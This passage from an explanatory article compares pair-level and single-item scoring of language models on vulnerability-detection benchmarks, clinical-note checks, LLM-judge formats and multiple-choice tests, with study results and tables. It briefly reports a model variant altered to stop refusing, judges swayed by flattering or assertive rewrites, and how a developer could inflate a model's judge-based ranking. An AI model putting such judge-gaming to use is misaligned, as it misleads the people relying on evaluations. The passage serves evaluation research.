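The first section gave the pair outcomes for a model that ignores the text and flags each item with probability p. Its F1 on balanced data also depends only on p. Over n pairs, we expect np true positives, np false positives and n(1 − p) false negatives. F1 is twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false positives and the false negatives, so here it is 2np / (2np + np + n(1 − p)), or 2p/(1 + 2p).

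| p | Pair correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 19% | 6% | 56% | 19% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 19% | 56% | 6% | 19% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |

F1 rises with p, while the share of correct pairs peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 1. If a developer reworded the prompt so that this model flagged every item instead of half of them, F1 would rise from 0.50 to 0.67, but the model would get no pairs correct.

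### The net score

Cichoń and Dmitruk's net score is the share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed pairs, which is the remedy for guessing described in the first section. The model flags the vulnerable function in correct and both-flagged pairs, and the patched function in reversed and both-flagged pairs. Subtracting the second total from the first cancels the both-flagged pairs, so the net score equals sensitivity minus the false alarm rate, or sensitivity + specificity − 1. A net score of 16 points is therefore equivalent to a balanced accuracy of 58%, and anyone can calculate either figure without knowing which functions belong together.

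The pair-correct rate does depend on the pairing. Suppose two models have the same sensitivity and specificity, but one gives both versions the same verdict more often. That model has more both-flagged pairs, and each extra one means one fewer correct pair and one fewer reversed pair. Its pair-correct rate is therefore lower, but its net score is the same. For both models, the pair-correct rate still cannot exceed the lower of sensitivity and specificity.

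A pair-correct rate below 25%, which is what coin flips would score, doesn't mean that a model does worse than guessing. The invented classifier in the section on probability theory ranked 92% of matched pairs correctly but was right on only 60% of single notes, because most of its evidence came from content that the two notes shared. Under pair-level scoring, it would get about 20% of pairs right, flag both notes in 40% and clear both in 40%. It would reverse only about 0.5% of pairs, whereas coin flips would reverse 25%.

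### Vulnerable code

Ding and colleagues introduced PrimeVul in 2024. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, got 12.9% of the pairs right and flagged both versions as vulnerable in 54%. Other groups followed with paired benchmarks, including VulnPatchPairs, PairVul (from fixes to the Linux kernel) and SecLLMHolmes, a small hand-picked set. *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz, Teo and colleagues, 2025) introduced JitVul, with 879 pairs drawn from PrimeVul's data. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.66 on JitVul but got 1% of the pairs right.

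Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models on all five of these benchmarks and on 1,000 pairs pooled from several sources. Each model judged every function three times, and the majority verdict counted. Across the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, pair-correct rates ranged from 6% to 25% and F1 from 0.36 to 0.68.

The table shows how three of the models scored on the pooled pairs. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 had successors by the end of 2026, so their scores don't show what the best current models can do. Qwen3-8B is a small open model.

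| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair correct | 11.1% | 17.7% | 20.7% |
| Both flagged | 81.9% | 53.3% | 44.3% |
| Both cleared | 5.1% | 27.1% | 23.7% |
| Reversed | 1.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Net score (points) | 9.2 | 15.8 | 9.5 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1, followed by Opus 4.8 and then Qwen3-8B. The order is reversed on the pair-correct rate. Opus 4.8 has the highest net score, and the other two score about the same.

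GPT-5.2 flagged 88% of the functions, and its F1 of 0.672 is barely above the 0.667 that a model would get by flagging all of them. Qwen3-8B leads in correct pairs, but it also reversed many more than Opus 4.8 did. It gave the versions before and after the patch different verdicts in 319 pairs and was right in 207 of them (65%). Opus 4.8 did so in only 196 pairs but was right in 177 (90%).

A model that ignored the text and flagged functions as often as Opus 4.8 would get 23% of pairs right, more than Opus 4.8's 18%. It would reverse both labels in another 23%.

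Across the 42 combinations, F1 had a rank correlation of +0.86 with the both-flagged rate but only +0.16 with the pair-correct rate, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. Some of the first correlation is arithmetic, since every both-flagged pair adds a true positive to F1. This also makes F1 a poor guide to how many pairs a model gets right. GPT-5.2 had the highest or joint highest F1 on five of the six sets but never placed above fifth of seven on correct pairs.

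Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that a score for separate functions depends more on the model's flag rate than on the model itself. Their evidence supports this for F1 but not for balanced accuracy, which is also calculated from separate functions and is the net score on another scale.

### Why the two versions get the same verdict

The researchers also ran 61 open models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters on the pooled pairs. Of the 68 models in total, 65 had a pair-correct rate below 25%, and 37 had a net score indistinguishable from zero. Sixty-four models gave the two versions the same verdict more often than they would have if the verdicts were independent. Cichoń and Dmitruk infer that the text shared by both versions determines the verdict.

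This fairly describes many of the models but is too strong for the rest. Thirty had a net score reliably above zero, so the patch changed some of their verdicts in the right direction. The highest net score was 22 points.

Models that respond mostly to the text a pair shares could still rank its two versions correctly, as the invented classifier does for 92% of pairs. To test this on six of the open models, the researchers asked whether each function was vulnerable and recorded the probability of "yes" instead of the verdict. If shared text and a fixed threshold were hiding a good ranking, the vulnerable version should usually have received the higher probability, but it did so in only 45% to 55% of pairs. A probe trained on the same models' activations ranked the pairs much better, but it seems to respond to the kind of code that patches add, as the previous section explained.

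These six models have at most 14 billion parameters, and they gave the probabilities without writing out any reasoning first. The result may not hold for a model like Opus 4.8.

The low scores don't seem to come from the way the researchers collected the answers. With a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, GPT-5.2 often ran out of space and gave no verdict 19% of the time. Raising the limit to 32,768 tokens fixed this but increased its pair-correct rate by only about 2 points on 90 pairs, which could be chance. The researchers also had other LLMs judge each full answer's conclusion, instead of relying on the line that stated the verdict, and this changed the pair-correct rate by 0.1 points for the median model.

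A few models' scores changed much more. One was a version of gpt-oss-20b modified to stop it refusing requests. It wrote "vulnerable" for both functions in 99% of pairs and got 0.6% of pairs right. The LLMs that read its full answers often found that the analysis contradicted the verdict, and they scored 16% to 18% of pairs as right.

Cichoń and Dmitruk used only one prompt wording, which is a bigger gap, because wording can move a model's threshold.

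### Clinical notes

Zhang and Beheshti did vary the wording. They gave 15 open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, notes from four test sets in English, Chinese and Japanese. One prompt asked for an ordinary clinical review, and the other told the model to prefer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous. All the models are old by late-2026 standards.

Averaged over all the sets and settings, 13 of the 15 models got fewer than 25% of pairs right. The exceptions were Qwen 3-32B with 28% and UltraMedical 70B with 26%. The paper describes the other 13 as below the level of random discrimination, but this is misleading for the reason given above. A model's net score is approximately its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 100, and by this estimate 14 of the 15 models score above zero.

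| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Pair correct | Approximate net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 69% | 51% | 28% | 21 |
| MedGemma 27B | 61% | 56% | 23% | 17 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 64% | 51% | 20% | 15 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 56% | 49% | 12% | 6 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94% | 7% | 5% | 1 |

MedGemma 27B and Llama 3.1-70B have a modest ability to tell faulty notes from correct ones, even though their pair-correct rates are below the 25% expected from coin flips. Gemma 3-4B has almost no such ability. It flags nearly every note, and the resulting low specificity limits it to about 7% of pairs correct. On the English exam-based set, the three models with the highest F1, including Gemma 3-4B, had the lowest pair-correct rates.

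Zhang and Beheshti measure how much the verdicts within a pair depend on each other by dividing the pair-correct rate by sensitivity times specificity, the rate expected if the verdicts were independent. This ratio, which they call the independence ratio, averaged 0.73 and was below 1 for all 60 combinations of model and test set.

The theory predicts a ratio below 1 for matched pairs whenever a model reacts to content that both notes share. Such a ratio shows that the two verdicts tend to agree, but it doesn't measure how well the model detects errors. For example, the invented classifier that ranks 92% of pairs correctly has a ratio of about 0.55. In the Japanese set, part of the dependence may also come from the data, because 190 faulty notes are paired with only 105 correct ones, so one verdict on a correct note can count in several pairs.

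The choice of prompt had a large effect on the flag rate. Seven of the 15 models, on at least one test set, flagged 60% or more of the notes with the ordinary prompt but under 40% with the cautious one. Llama 3.1-70B got between 9% and 45% of pairs right on one English set, depending on the prompt and how the researchers sampled its answers. But at least 13 models got fewer than 25% of pairs right on average with either prompt.

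The researchers also ran OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 mini on the English exam-based set. It got 42% of pairs right, compared with 24% for the best open model there. Its balanced accuracy was 69%, or a net score of about 38 points. Consistently low scores are therefore not inevitable on this kind of test, even for a fairly small commercial model.

### Finding the sentence but not judging it

Zhang and Beheshti examined the evidence models quoted for their verdicts to find out why the models flag both notes in a pair. In one of their illustrations, the faulty note gives *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause of an infection and the correct note gives *Haemophilus influenzae*. A model might quote the sentence about the bacterium in both notes and call both wrong. It would have found the relevant sentence but failed to tell which version was correct.

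When models flagged both notes in a pair from the exam-based set, they quoted the erroneous sentence in the faulty note 70% of the time on average. Picking a sentence at random would succeed 13% of the time. In 38% of these pairs, the models also quoted the matching sentence in the correct note.

A random sentence is a weak baseline, though, because the altered sentence contains the answer to an exam question, such as a diagnosis or a treatment, which is an obvious place to look for an error in any note. The correct notes are a better comparison. The published shares imply that models quoted the matching sentence in at most about 50% of them. So models picked out this sentence more often when it was wrong, even in pairs where the verdict didn't change. The quotations show which sentence a model picked out, but not necessarily the real reason for its verdict.

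### The 90.8% result on PrimeVul

*TREAT* reports a pair-correct rate of 90.8% for GPT-4.1 on PrimeVul pairs, far above the results in other work. The best result Cichoń and Dmitruk found in earlier papers for an untuned model on any published set of pairs was about 22%. They also cite a multi-agent system that reached 64% on PrimeVul.

*TREAT* uses the same four outcomes as Ding and colleagues, so the scoring doesn't explain the difference. But in *TREAT* the model sees both versions in one prompt, as the first section noted. The 90.8% therefore doesn't measure separate judgments and doesn't belong in a list with scores that do.

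The table shows four of the 26 models. The accuracy column comes from a different sample of PrimeVul functions, which the models judged one at a time.

| Model | Accuracy, single functions | Both labels right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.8% | 90.8% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.5% | 81.7% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 25.6% | 72.4% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
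| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.3% | 12.8% | 0.5% | 79.3% | 7.4% |

GPT-4.1 gave the two versions different labels in 98% of pairs, almost as if it were making a forced choice, although it was free to flag both or neither. Llama 3.3 70B cleared both versions in most pairs, so seeing them together didn't help it in the same way. Ten of the 26 models got more than 70% of pairs right, although *TREAT* describes the paired task as the harder one.

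DeepSeek-R1 allows the closest comparison of the two procedures because Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested it on PrimeVul pairs. It got 17% right when it judged the functions separately, compared with 82% in *TREAT*. The samples and prompts differed, and the model versions may have too, so the 65-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of showing both functions together.

*TREAT* does not include an experiment that would explain the high scores. The models may have based their answers on what the patch does, or only on the fact that one version was longer or had an extra check. The paper also doesn't report the order of the functions. If the vulnerable one always came first, a model that usually answered "vulnerable, then benign" would usually be right without analyzing the code.

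### Functions that need their context

Low pair-correct rates may be partly due to the benchmark itself. Whether a function is safe can depend on the functions that call it and the ones it calls, and most of these tests omit those functions.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, give a real example. A function adds up the length of a message in a variable that can't hold a value above 64 kilobytes. A longer message makes the total wrap around, so the program reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. The patch switches to a larger type of variable. When GPT-4o was given only the patched function, it still reported a vulnerability. Its explanation was that the call to reserve memory might fail and return nothing, which would make the next step go wrong. But the program has its own version of that call, which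 shuts the program down on failure. Neither GPT-4o nor a human expert could have determined this from the function alone.

Pair-level scoring would count this pair as both flagged if GPT-4o also flagged the original function. Missing context can also inflate a model's results under ordinary scoring. In the same example, GPT-4o flagged the vulnerable version because an input might be shorter than 12 bytes, and this verdict counts as a true positive even though the reason was unrelated to the real flaw. Pair-level scoring is more resistant to such luck, because the same reason applies to the patched version, and a model that flags both versions gets no credit.

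Li and colleagues built a set of 2,000 pairs that included the relevant surrounding code, and had GPT-4o check whether each model's explanation was about the real vulnerability. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 67% accuracy, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that earlier tests underestimated LLMs. On balanced pairs, 67% accuracy corresponds to a net score of 34 points, higher than any in Cichoń and Dmitruk's study.

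Besides adding context, the prompts described the type of vulnerability to look for and marked the statements connected with it, so the models didn't have to search. The scoring was also more lenient, since flagging a patched function for an unrelated reason didn't automatically count as a false alarm. Either change could raise accuracy even if the extra code were useless.

Yildiz and colleagues tested more directly whether context helps. They gave GPT-4o the target function alone, with up to five functions that call it or that it calls, or with tools to look up such functions as needed. The table shows how many pairs GPT-4o got right with a plain prompt and with an instruction to reason step by step.

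| What GPT-4o received | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Function alone | 1.0% | 15.0% |
| Function and related functions | 1.0% | 18.7% |
| Function and lookup tools | 17.6% | 19.1% |

Adding related functions made no difference with the plain prompt. The tools helped a lot, but they also made the model work in several steps. Asking for step-by-step reasoning produced most of the same gain without any context, and with that reasoning, context added only about 4 points. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a stronger model might make better use of the extra code.

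Some pairs are probably impossible to judge from the function alone. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a manual inspection by Risse and colleagues (2025), which found that many functions are vulnerable only because of the code that calls them. But models could still score much higher even if a large share of pairs were impossible. If a third were impossible, a model that gave both versions the same verdict in those pairs and judged all the others correctly would score 67%. Its score would fall to 25% only if three-quarters were impossible. Cichoń and Dmitruk didn't measure what share of pairs is impossible, or how well human experts do on the same pairs.

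## LLM judges: when comparing helps and when it hurts

Developers often use LLMs to grade other LLMs' answers, for example to rank models on a leaderboard. Such a judge can score each answer separately or pick the better of two answers to the same request. Many researchers have tried both formats on the same answers.

Their results bear on a question that the self-recognition experiments left open. To compare separate scoring with side-by-side judging, researchers usually treat the higher-scoring answer as the judge's choice. Neither method then needs a threshold, so a large difference between them must come from how seeing both answers affects the judge, or from how the researchers handle ties and order.

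### Turning scores into choices

Most judges use a scale of only five or ten points, so equal scores are common. Researchers treat these ties differently. *AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that assess speech, gives a tie half credit. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026), a test of judging mathematical proofs, counts it as wrong. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) accepts "tie" as a third answer and counts it as correct if human experts also scored the two texts equally.

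Suppose a judge scores answers separately, and the better answer scores higher in 50 of 100 pairs, lower in 10, and the same in 40. The judge's accuracy is 70% if ties earn half credit and 50% if they count as wrong. If the judge then picks the better answer in 65% of pairs when shown both together, the pairwise format has lowered its accuracy by 5 points under the first rule or raised it by 15 under the second.

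Some researchers avoid most ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If a judge gives a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 6, they record 6.6.

Alali and colleagues' results show how much ties can matter. They asked 12 open-weight LLMs to assess replies to hateful posts on four qualities, using three styles of prompt. They measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Across all 144 combinations of model, quality and prompt style, neither format was significantly better, whether the two replies answered the same post (p = 0.07) or different posts (p = 0.19).

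This overall result combines two opposite effects. In 47 of their 48 combinations, four of the models gave every reply a score of 1, so all their pairs became ties and their kappa was zero. Three of these four agreed slightly with the experts on coherence when they chose directly between two replies. But some models that varied their scores did better when they scored replies separately. On coherence, Qwen 2.5 72B reached a kappa of 0.35 from separate scores and 0.25 from direct choices, a significant difference. The experts had also scored each reply separately, which may favour judges that do the same.

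Matching mattered in this study too. When the replies answered different posts, Qwen 2.5 72B's kappa on coherence fell from 0.25 to 0.06 for direct choices and from 0.35 to 0.08 for separate scores. Seeing two replies together can't explain the second drop, since the judge scored each reply alone. V-JEPA's surprise scores also worked better within matched pairs. The experts' scores may be less comparable across posts too.

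### A second answer as an anchor

The largest gains come from a task whose scores are hard to interpret. For *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected 6,423 pairs of LLM answers in 47 language varieties. Native speakers graded each answer from 1 to 5 on a quality such as fluency or local tone. Eight LLMs then graded a test set of these answers, both one at a time and in pairs. The judges gave each answer its own grade in both formats, and the researchers inferred a win, loss or tie from the grades.

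The table shows four of the judges. Macro F1 measures how well the grades match the human ones.

| Judge | Preference accuracy, one at a time | Preference accuracy, two at a time | Macro F1 of grades, one at a time | Macro F1 of grades, two at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 50% | 22% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37% | 55% | 28% | 38% |
| o3 | 45% | 59% | 27% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42% | 59% | 32% | 39% |

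Preference accuracy rose by 10 to 18 points across the eight judges. The grades also improved, so seeing the second answer did more than break ties.

Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that the second answer anchors the judge's grades. A judge that sees only one fairly fluent answer has no reference point for separating a 4 from a 5, which a clumsier answer beside it would provide. Other anchors helped much less. Three graded examples improved the grades but barely changed the preferences. A detailed marking guide raised average preference accuracy by 2.5 points when answers were graded singly and about 1 point when they were graded in pairs. In an average of the published figures, the guide narrowed the gap between the formats only from about 17 points to 15.

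Part of the gain may come from how the human grades were collected. The annotators also saw both answers, so their grades probably reflect the comparison, and a judge that sees only one answer lacks information they had. This objection is weaker for speech, because Manakul and colleagues used three collections of recordings that people had rated for quality on an absolute scale, and still found the pairwise format consistently more reliable.

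A model may compare two items poorly even when both are in the same prompt. When Manakul and colleagues asked GPT-4o-Audio which of two recordings had faster speech, it was right 47% of the time when they gave it separate files and 54% when they joined the recordings into one.

Li and colleagues found that a model may need training to make comparisons. They fine-tuned a small, 2-billion-parameter LLM to choose actions for software agents. After ordinary training, it picked the tool with the median price in only 36% of unfamiliar cases, even though it was given every price. Replacing a tenth of the training examples with comparison problems raised this to 81%.

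On ordinary decisions, neither method was consistently better. Scoring the candidates together worked slightly better for choosing which function to call (93% against 91%), but scoring them separately worked much better on another set of choices (63% against 42%). Li and colleagues attribute part of the larger gap to the answer format, because in joint scoring the model answered with an option letter, and its choice could be sensitive to the options' positions.

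They also found that a version of the model that could process candidates together beat separate scoring by 2 to 4 points on yes-or-no decisions. Each decision involved only one candidate, so the gain couldn't have come from comparison. It came from the model outputting "yes" less often, which moved its threshold closer to the right place.

### Ranking translations and finding their errors

An LLM judge can get better at ranking two texts without getting better at finding errors in either. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) used 300 English passages, each with two Russian translations. They asked LLM judges to mark every error in a translation and score its accuracy and fluency. The judges saw the two translations either one at a time or together, and wrote a separate report on each translation.

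Seeing both translations improved the ranking by accuracy and by fluency for all three LLMs tested. It did not improve error detection. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash, with F1 for the second column calculated from precision and recall:

| Measure | One translation | Both translations |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the pair correctly by accuracy | 59% | 67% |
| Ranks the pair correctly by fluency | 67% | 74% |
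| Share of real errors found (recall) | 39% | 33% |
| Share of marked errors that are real (precision) | 49% | 54% |
| F1 for error detection | 43% | 40% |

The second translation seems to have raised the judge's threshold for reporting errors, which would explain the higher precision and lower recall. This may be because a phrase looks more acceptable when another translator has made a similar choice.

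People did benefit from seeing both translations. Russian speakers with good English but no training in translation had an F1 of 38% when they saw one translation and 43% when they saw both, mainly because they found more of the errors. The experts whose marks served as the reference also saw both translations, which may favour that format.

The second translation can also have errors, unlike the corrected note in a matched pair, so a judge can't find the errors just by looking for where the two translations differ.

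### When the difference misleads

Comparison helps least when the most noticeable difference between two answers favors the worse one. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM judges on two sets of paired answers. One is MT-Bench, which contains ordinary LLM answers and records which ones people preferred. The other is the adversarial part of LLMBar, which has 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks impressive but does not. The table shows the accuracy of the four judges with results on both sets.

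| Judge | LLMBar, separate scores | LLMBar, side by side | MT-Bench, separate scores | MT-Bench, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Every judge was less accurate on LLMBar and more accurate on MT-Bench when it compared answers side by side. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 36% on LLMBar this way, well below the 50% that guessing would give, so it must have favored the more polished answer. GPT-4o lost only 2 points on LLMBar, or six pairs.

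Some of the gain on MT-Bench may come from ties. On MT-Bench, which allows ties, the researchers used the judge's scores directly and counted equal scores as ties. On LLMBar, which has no ties, they used probability-weighted scores. The two halves of the table therefore differ in scoring method as well as answers.

Jeong and colleagues think that LLM judges, like people, rely on superficial features when they compare options directly. In 64 of 100 wrong side-by-side verdicts, the judge's explanation had correctly described a flaw in the answer it then chose. This evidence is weakened by the prompt, which asked for the weaknesses of both answers, because a judge can list a real flaw without giving it much weight.

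Their PREPAIR method provides better evidence. The judge first analyses each answer separately, then sees both answers with both analyses. As a control, they had judges write the same kind of analyses while looking at both answers. On LLMBar, GPT-4o-mini scored 78% with the separate analyses and 69% with the joint ones, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 54% and 38%. So for these two judges, seeing the other answer during the analysis caused much of the loss in accuracy. GPT-4o scored 86% either way. PREPAIR can also reduce accuracy on ordinary answers. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o-mini scored 3 points lower with it than with a plain side-by-side choice.

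In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, then had another LLM add a misleading feature to the losing answer by making it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when it compared the two side by side, but in only 9% when it scored them separately. Larger judges were not clearly more resistant. Qwen 2.5 switched less often at 72 billion parameters than at 3 billion, but Llama 3 switched more often at 70 billion than at 3 billion.

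These figures show how often verdicts changed, and some changes may have been correct because the rewrite improved the answer. Separate scores can also look robust because they miss differences between answers. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would never change its verdict. In a second test, Tripathi and colleagues asked judges to assess only whether answers followed a set of formatting instructions. All of them did, so a tie was correct. Separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of pairs, while side-by-side judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, even though the prompt allowed ties. A high tie rate was right here, but it would be a weakness if the answers really differed.

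This second test paired an original answer with a rewritten version that differed only in its added confidence, wordiness or flattery. As in other matched pairs, comparing the two makes that difference stand out.

### Swapping the order

Ulusan and colleagues' test uses 250 pairs of proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. One proof in each pair is correct and the other contains a planted mistake. In the pairwise format, a judge sees each pair in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the correct proof both times. A judge that guesses at random would score 25% on average, and one that always picks the first proof would score zero.

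The rule works like pair-level scoring, and the published figures can be split into four outcomes in the same way. The last column is ordinary accuracy averaged over the two orders.

| Judge | Separate scores | Correct proof both times | First position both times | Second position both times | Wrong proof both times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 77% |
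| GPT-5.2 | 49% | 40% | 30% | 19% | 11% | 64% |
| Selene-1-70B | 47% | 44% | 6% | 16% | 34% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 14% | 9% | 86% | 0% | 5% | 52% |

Claude Opus 4.5 appears to do worse in the pairwise format if the judge must be right in both orders (60% against 70%), but better if the two orders are averaged (77%). Selene-1-70B, an LLM trained specifically as a judge, beats GPT-5.2 when it must be right in both orders but has lower average accuracy. Selene more often chooses the same proof in both orders, but in a third of the pairs that proof is the wrong one.

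The separate scores don't show which format is better either, because ties count as wrong. With half credit for ties, GPT-5.2's 49% could rise to as much as 74%, if all its misses were ties. Its pairwise average of 64% falls between the two.

Some judges do much worse under the strict rule. Gödel-Prover-SFT, a model trained to write proofs, drops from 36% when it scores each proof separately to 0.8%. Ulusan and colleagues attribute this to position bias, which clearly explains the low score of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B but may not fully explain those of the Gödel models. A judge that always picks the same position is right in exactly one of the two orders, so its accuracies in the two orders add up to 100%. For the related model Gödel-Prover-V2-8B, they were 11% and 5%. Either it could tell the proofs apart and nearly always picked the wrong one, or, more plausibly, it often failed to give a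 usable answer.

Position bias depends on the judge and the task. Popov and colleagues found no significant difference when they reversed the order of the two translations.

### Unstable choices and reliable rankings

An LLM that samples its answers can give a different verdict each time, so some reversals after a swap would also happen without one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict, and for about a quarter of the pairs, more than 20% did. A majority vote needed 11 trials to match the 50-trial result 95% of the time. Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers between trials, so position bias may account for some of this instability.

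When the same judges scored each answer separately, the scores were nearly equal. The average gap was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on a scale of 1 to 10. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can produce a winner even when the judge has little or no preference.

But for half of the pairs, no more than about 5% of verdicts went against the majority, even though the scores were so close. The average score was above 9, which left little room to score one good answer above another. The judges may have detected real differences that the scale couldn't show, or they may have consistently favored some style. The pairs have no known right answers, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

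Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, had 10 to 27 models answer each of five benchmarks whose questions have known answers, and asked a judge which of two answers it was more confident in. They combined these choices into a ranking of the models, using a method similar to Elo ratings. On four of the benchmarks, with the small open model gpt-oss-20b as judge, this ranking disagreed with the true accuracy ranking on only 6% to 9% of model pairs.

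The fifth benchmark, SimpleQA, was much harder for the judge, which could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself. The ranking from its pairwise choices disagreed with the true ranking on 20% of model pairs, compared with 38% when it labelled each answer as correct or incorrect. Comparison also worked better for two of the three other weak judges, but not for Gemma 3 27B, whose errors in direct labelling happened to follow the accuracy ranking. A strong judge, o3, did about as well with either method.

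A weak judge can produce a good ranking. Suppose model A answers 60% of questions correctly and model B 50%, independently of each other. Only A is right on 30% of the questions, and only B on 20%. If the judge picks the right answer 70% of the time when only one model is right, and guesses on all other questions, A wins 52% of the comparisons (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5). Random errors pull the result towards 50% but don't reverse it, so A will come out ahead with enough questions.

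The win rate gives almost no information about how good either model is. If A were right on only 20% of questions and B on 10%, A would again win 52% of the time.

The judge's errors aren't all random. In about 58% of Remeli and Hardt's comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the choice. Yet a ranking based only on these comparisons disagreed with the true ranking on just 16% of model pairs. One reason was that less accurate models often repeated themselves after their final answer. When the researchers added such repetition to one of two answers that were both right or both wrong, o3's chance of choosing that answer fell from 65% to 29%. The repetition had no clear effect when one answer was right and the other wrong.

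In this experiment the cue improved the ranking, because the models that repeated themselves were usually worse. A developer could raise a weak model's rank by removing the repetition from its answers, without making it any more accurate. Remeli and Hardt did not test how accurate their rankings remain when models are tuned to win comparisons.

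## Comparing scores from the two formats fairly

Suppose a model scores 70% on single items and 90% in pairs. The 90% may be too high because the pairs give the model help it won't have in practice, and the 70% may be too low because the single-item test may not bring out an ability the model has. Researchers have defended both readings in arguments about multiple-choice questions and grammar.

### Multiple-choice questions

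*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes two common ways to score LLMs on multiple-choice questions. In separate scoring, the prompt contains the question without the options. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation, usually adjusted for length, and counts the most probable option as the model's answer. In listed scoring, the prompt includes all the options and the model picks a letter. Neither method needs a threshold.

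*In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) argued that scoring each answer option separately had made several tests look harder than they were. Listing the options together raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 64% to 93% on ARC Challenge and from 48% to 89% on OpenBookQA, both tests of science questions. On SIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, the gain was 24 points. Researchers had cited low SIQA scores as evidence that LLMs lack social common sense, but with the options listed, the best models scored within 5 points of people.

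Some questions can't be answered without seeing the other options. A model can't tell whether a puppy has "the greatest mass" without knowing whether the alternatives are lizards or elephants, though it can decide whether a jar of pickles "contains only a solution" by considering the pickles alone. Borchmann had GPT-4o sort the questions, and it classified 31% of ARC Challenge and 21% of the easier set, ARC Easy, as needing the other options. For these questions, the score from judging each option separately is clearly the misleading one.

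They can't explain the whole gain, though. If Llama 3.1 70B had done no better than guessing among four options on that 31% of ARC Challenge, and then got every one right once it saw the list, its accuracy would have risen by 23 points. It actually rose by 29. The rest must come from questions that a model could in principle answer option by option. Seeing the list may have helped it rule options out or pick up the kind of cue that Chandak and colleagues' classifier used. Separate scoring may also have understated its knowledge, since a correct answer can be improbable text.

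The choice of method also distorted measured progress. Developers rarely said which method they used, so Borchmann reran the tests both ways and checked which result was closer to the published score. Meta's published ARC Challenge score rose from 57% for Llama 2 70B to 93% for Llama 3 70B, but Meta had apparently switched from separate to listed scoring. When both models were scored the same way, the improvement was 7 points with separate scoring and 12 with listed scoring.

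Borchmann recommended listing the options for nearly all such tests. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, found more exceptions when they compared the two methods on 22 models and eight tests. These are averages for five of the tests, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | Options scored separately | Options listed |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 42% | 78% |
| CommonsenseQA | 40% | 69% |
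| WinoGrande | 66% | 58% |
| PIQA | 78% | 60% |
| HellaSwag | 71% | 34% |

The last three tests require a natural continuation of a text, which is close to what LLMs learn to produce in training. Borchmann had made an exception for HellaSwag and WinoGrande but not for PIQA, where listing the options lowered scores by 18 points. On HellaSwag, the models scored 34% with the options listed, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. They scored 71% without seeing the options, so the 34% mostly reflects trouble with the lettered format. Adding worked examples to the prompt narrowed these gaps but often didn't close them. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, found that separate scoring was more informative for small models and that listed scoring became competitive for larger ones.

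Unlike Borchmann, Chandak and colleagues would remove the options altogether. The model writes its own answer, and another LLM checks it against a reference answer. Several models' rankings changed significantly under this method. Borchmann also conceded that listed options might be easier to exploit through pattern recognition. Listing the options can therefore correct an unfairly low score from presenting them separately, but still overstate how well the model would answer open questions.

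### The grammar dispute

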